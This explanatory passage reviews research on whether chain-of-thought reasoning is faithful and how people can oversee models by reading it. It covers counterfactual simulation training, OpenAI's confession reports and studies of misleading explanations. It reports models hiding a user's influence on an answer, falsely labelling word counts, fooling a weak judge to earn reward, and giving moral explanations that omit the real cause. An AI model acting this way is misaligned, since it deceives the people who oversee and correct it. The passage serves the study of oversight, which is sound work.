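If rewarding verdicts doesn't make reasoning faithful, developers can try to reward faithfulness directly. Hase and Potts (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by comparing a model's answers to a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts how the first model answers without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if it leads the simulator to a correct prediction.

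When the prediction fails, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to pass the simulator's test. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more probable and the original less probable. The method penalizes reasoning that hides the cue's influence, but doesn't penalize the model for following the cue.

In one test question, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the user's opinion but justified its answer of no on moral grounds, without mentioning that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

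Training made it easier to detect when a cue had influenced an answer, with a gain of 35 points on a measure that combines catching influenced answers and recognizing uninfluenced ones. On a set of logical entailment questions, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A model that had merely learned to report every cue as an influence would have produced many more false alarms.

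The gains were smaller on more general pairs of questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets that improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on cues didn't carry over to these general pairs either.

Detection was even harder with cues against an option. For Qwen3-235B, it rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. The smaller gain is a concern for self-critique, which often consists of reasons for rejecting an answer.

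OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a different approach, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

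In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model writes that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate, but it still labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)". In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not just those where it broke an instruction. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, it concealed or missed about 9% of its violations. That share would be larger if violations were rarer.

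In a further experiment, OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions against a weak judge, which made the reward easy to exploit. The model learned to write answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. That is plausible when the evidence is visible in the answer, but less obviously true when the cause of a decision lies only in the model's activations.

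Almost all the missed violations occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. This is the circularity of self-critique again, since even an honest model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognize. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought. A model can count the words in its letter by rereading it, without remembering how it wrote them. Confessions are therefore good evidence about what a model did, but not necessarily about why. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, using confessions to identify violations and the chain of thought to see how the model reached its answer.

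### Reading critiques to oversee a model

People who oversee a model by reading its reasoning must decide how much to trust remarks like "I checked this and it's fine". If the remark is faithful, they can learn from it what the model evaluated and look for gaps in the check. An unfaithful remark may still be true, but it omits what caused the model's verdict, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do when that cause changes. A critic that approves code because its tests pass and one that approves it because the user sounds confident may write the same approvals for months, until, for example, a confident user submits code that fails its tests.

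Reasoning can still be useful for detecting misbehavior when it is an imperfect record of the computation, according to an argument by Baker and colleagues that Young cites. Mayne's team offers some support for this from 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions in health, business and ethics. They measured how well other models could predict a model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations removed up to a third of the prediction errors. Explanations that a different model had written for the same answer helped less, so the model's own explanation seems to contain information specific to that model.

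But the same team found cases where an explanation misled all five predictors. In one, GPT-5.2 justified a moral choice by citing a principle against actively causing harm, without mentioning gender, but it broke that principle when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

Measuring faithfulness has also become harder in the strongest models. Mayne and colleagues report that these models tend to ignore the planted hints that misled earlier ones, which leaves few influenced answers to examine. Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still have other unstated reasons that the hint test can't find. Boppana and colleagues recommend monitoring activations alongside the text, which could catch cases where a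 model has settled on an answer while its reasoning still reads as undecided.
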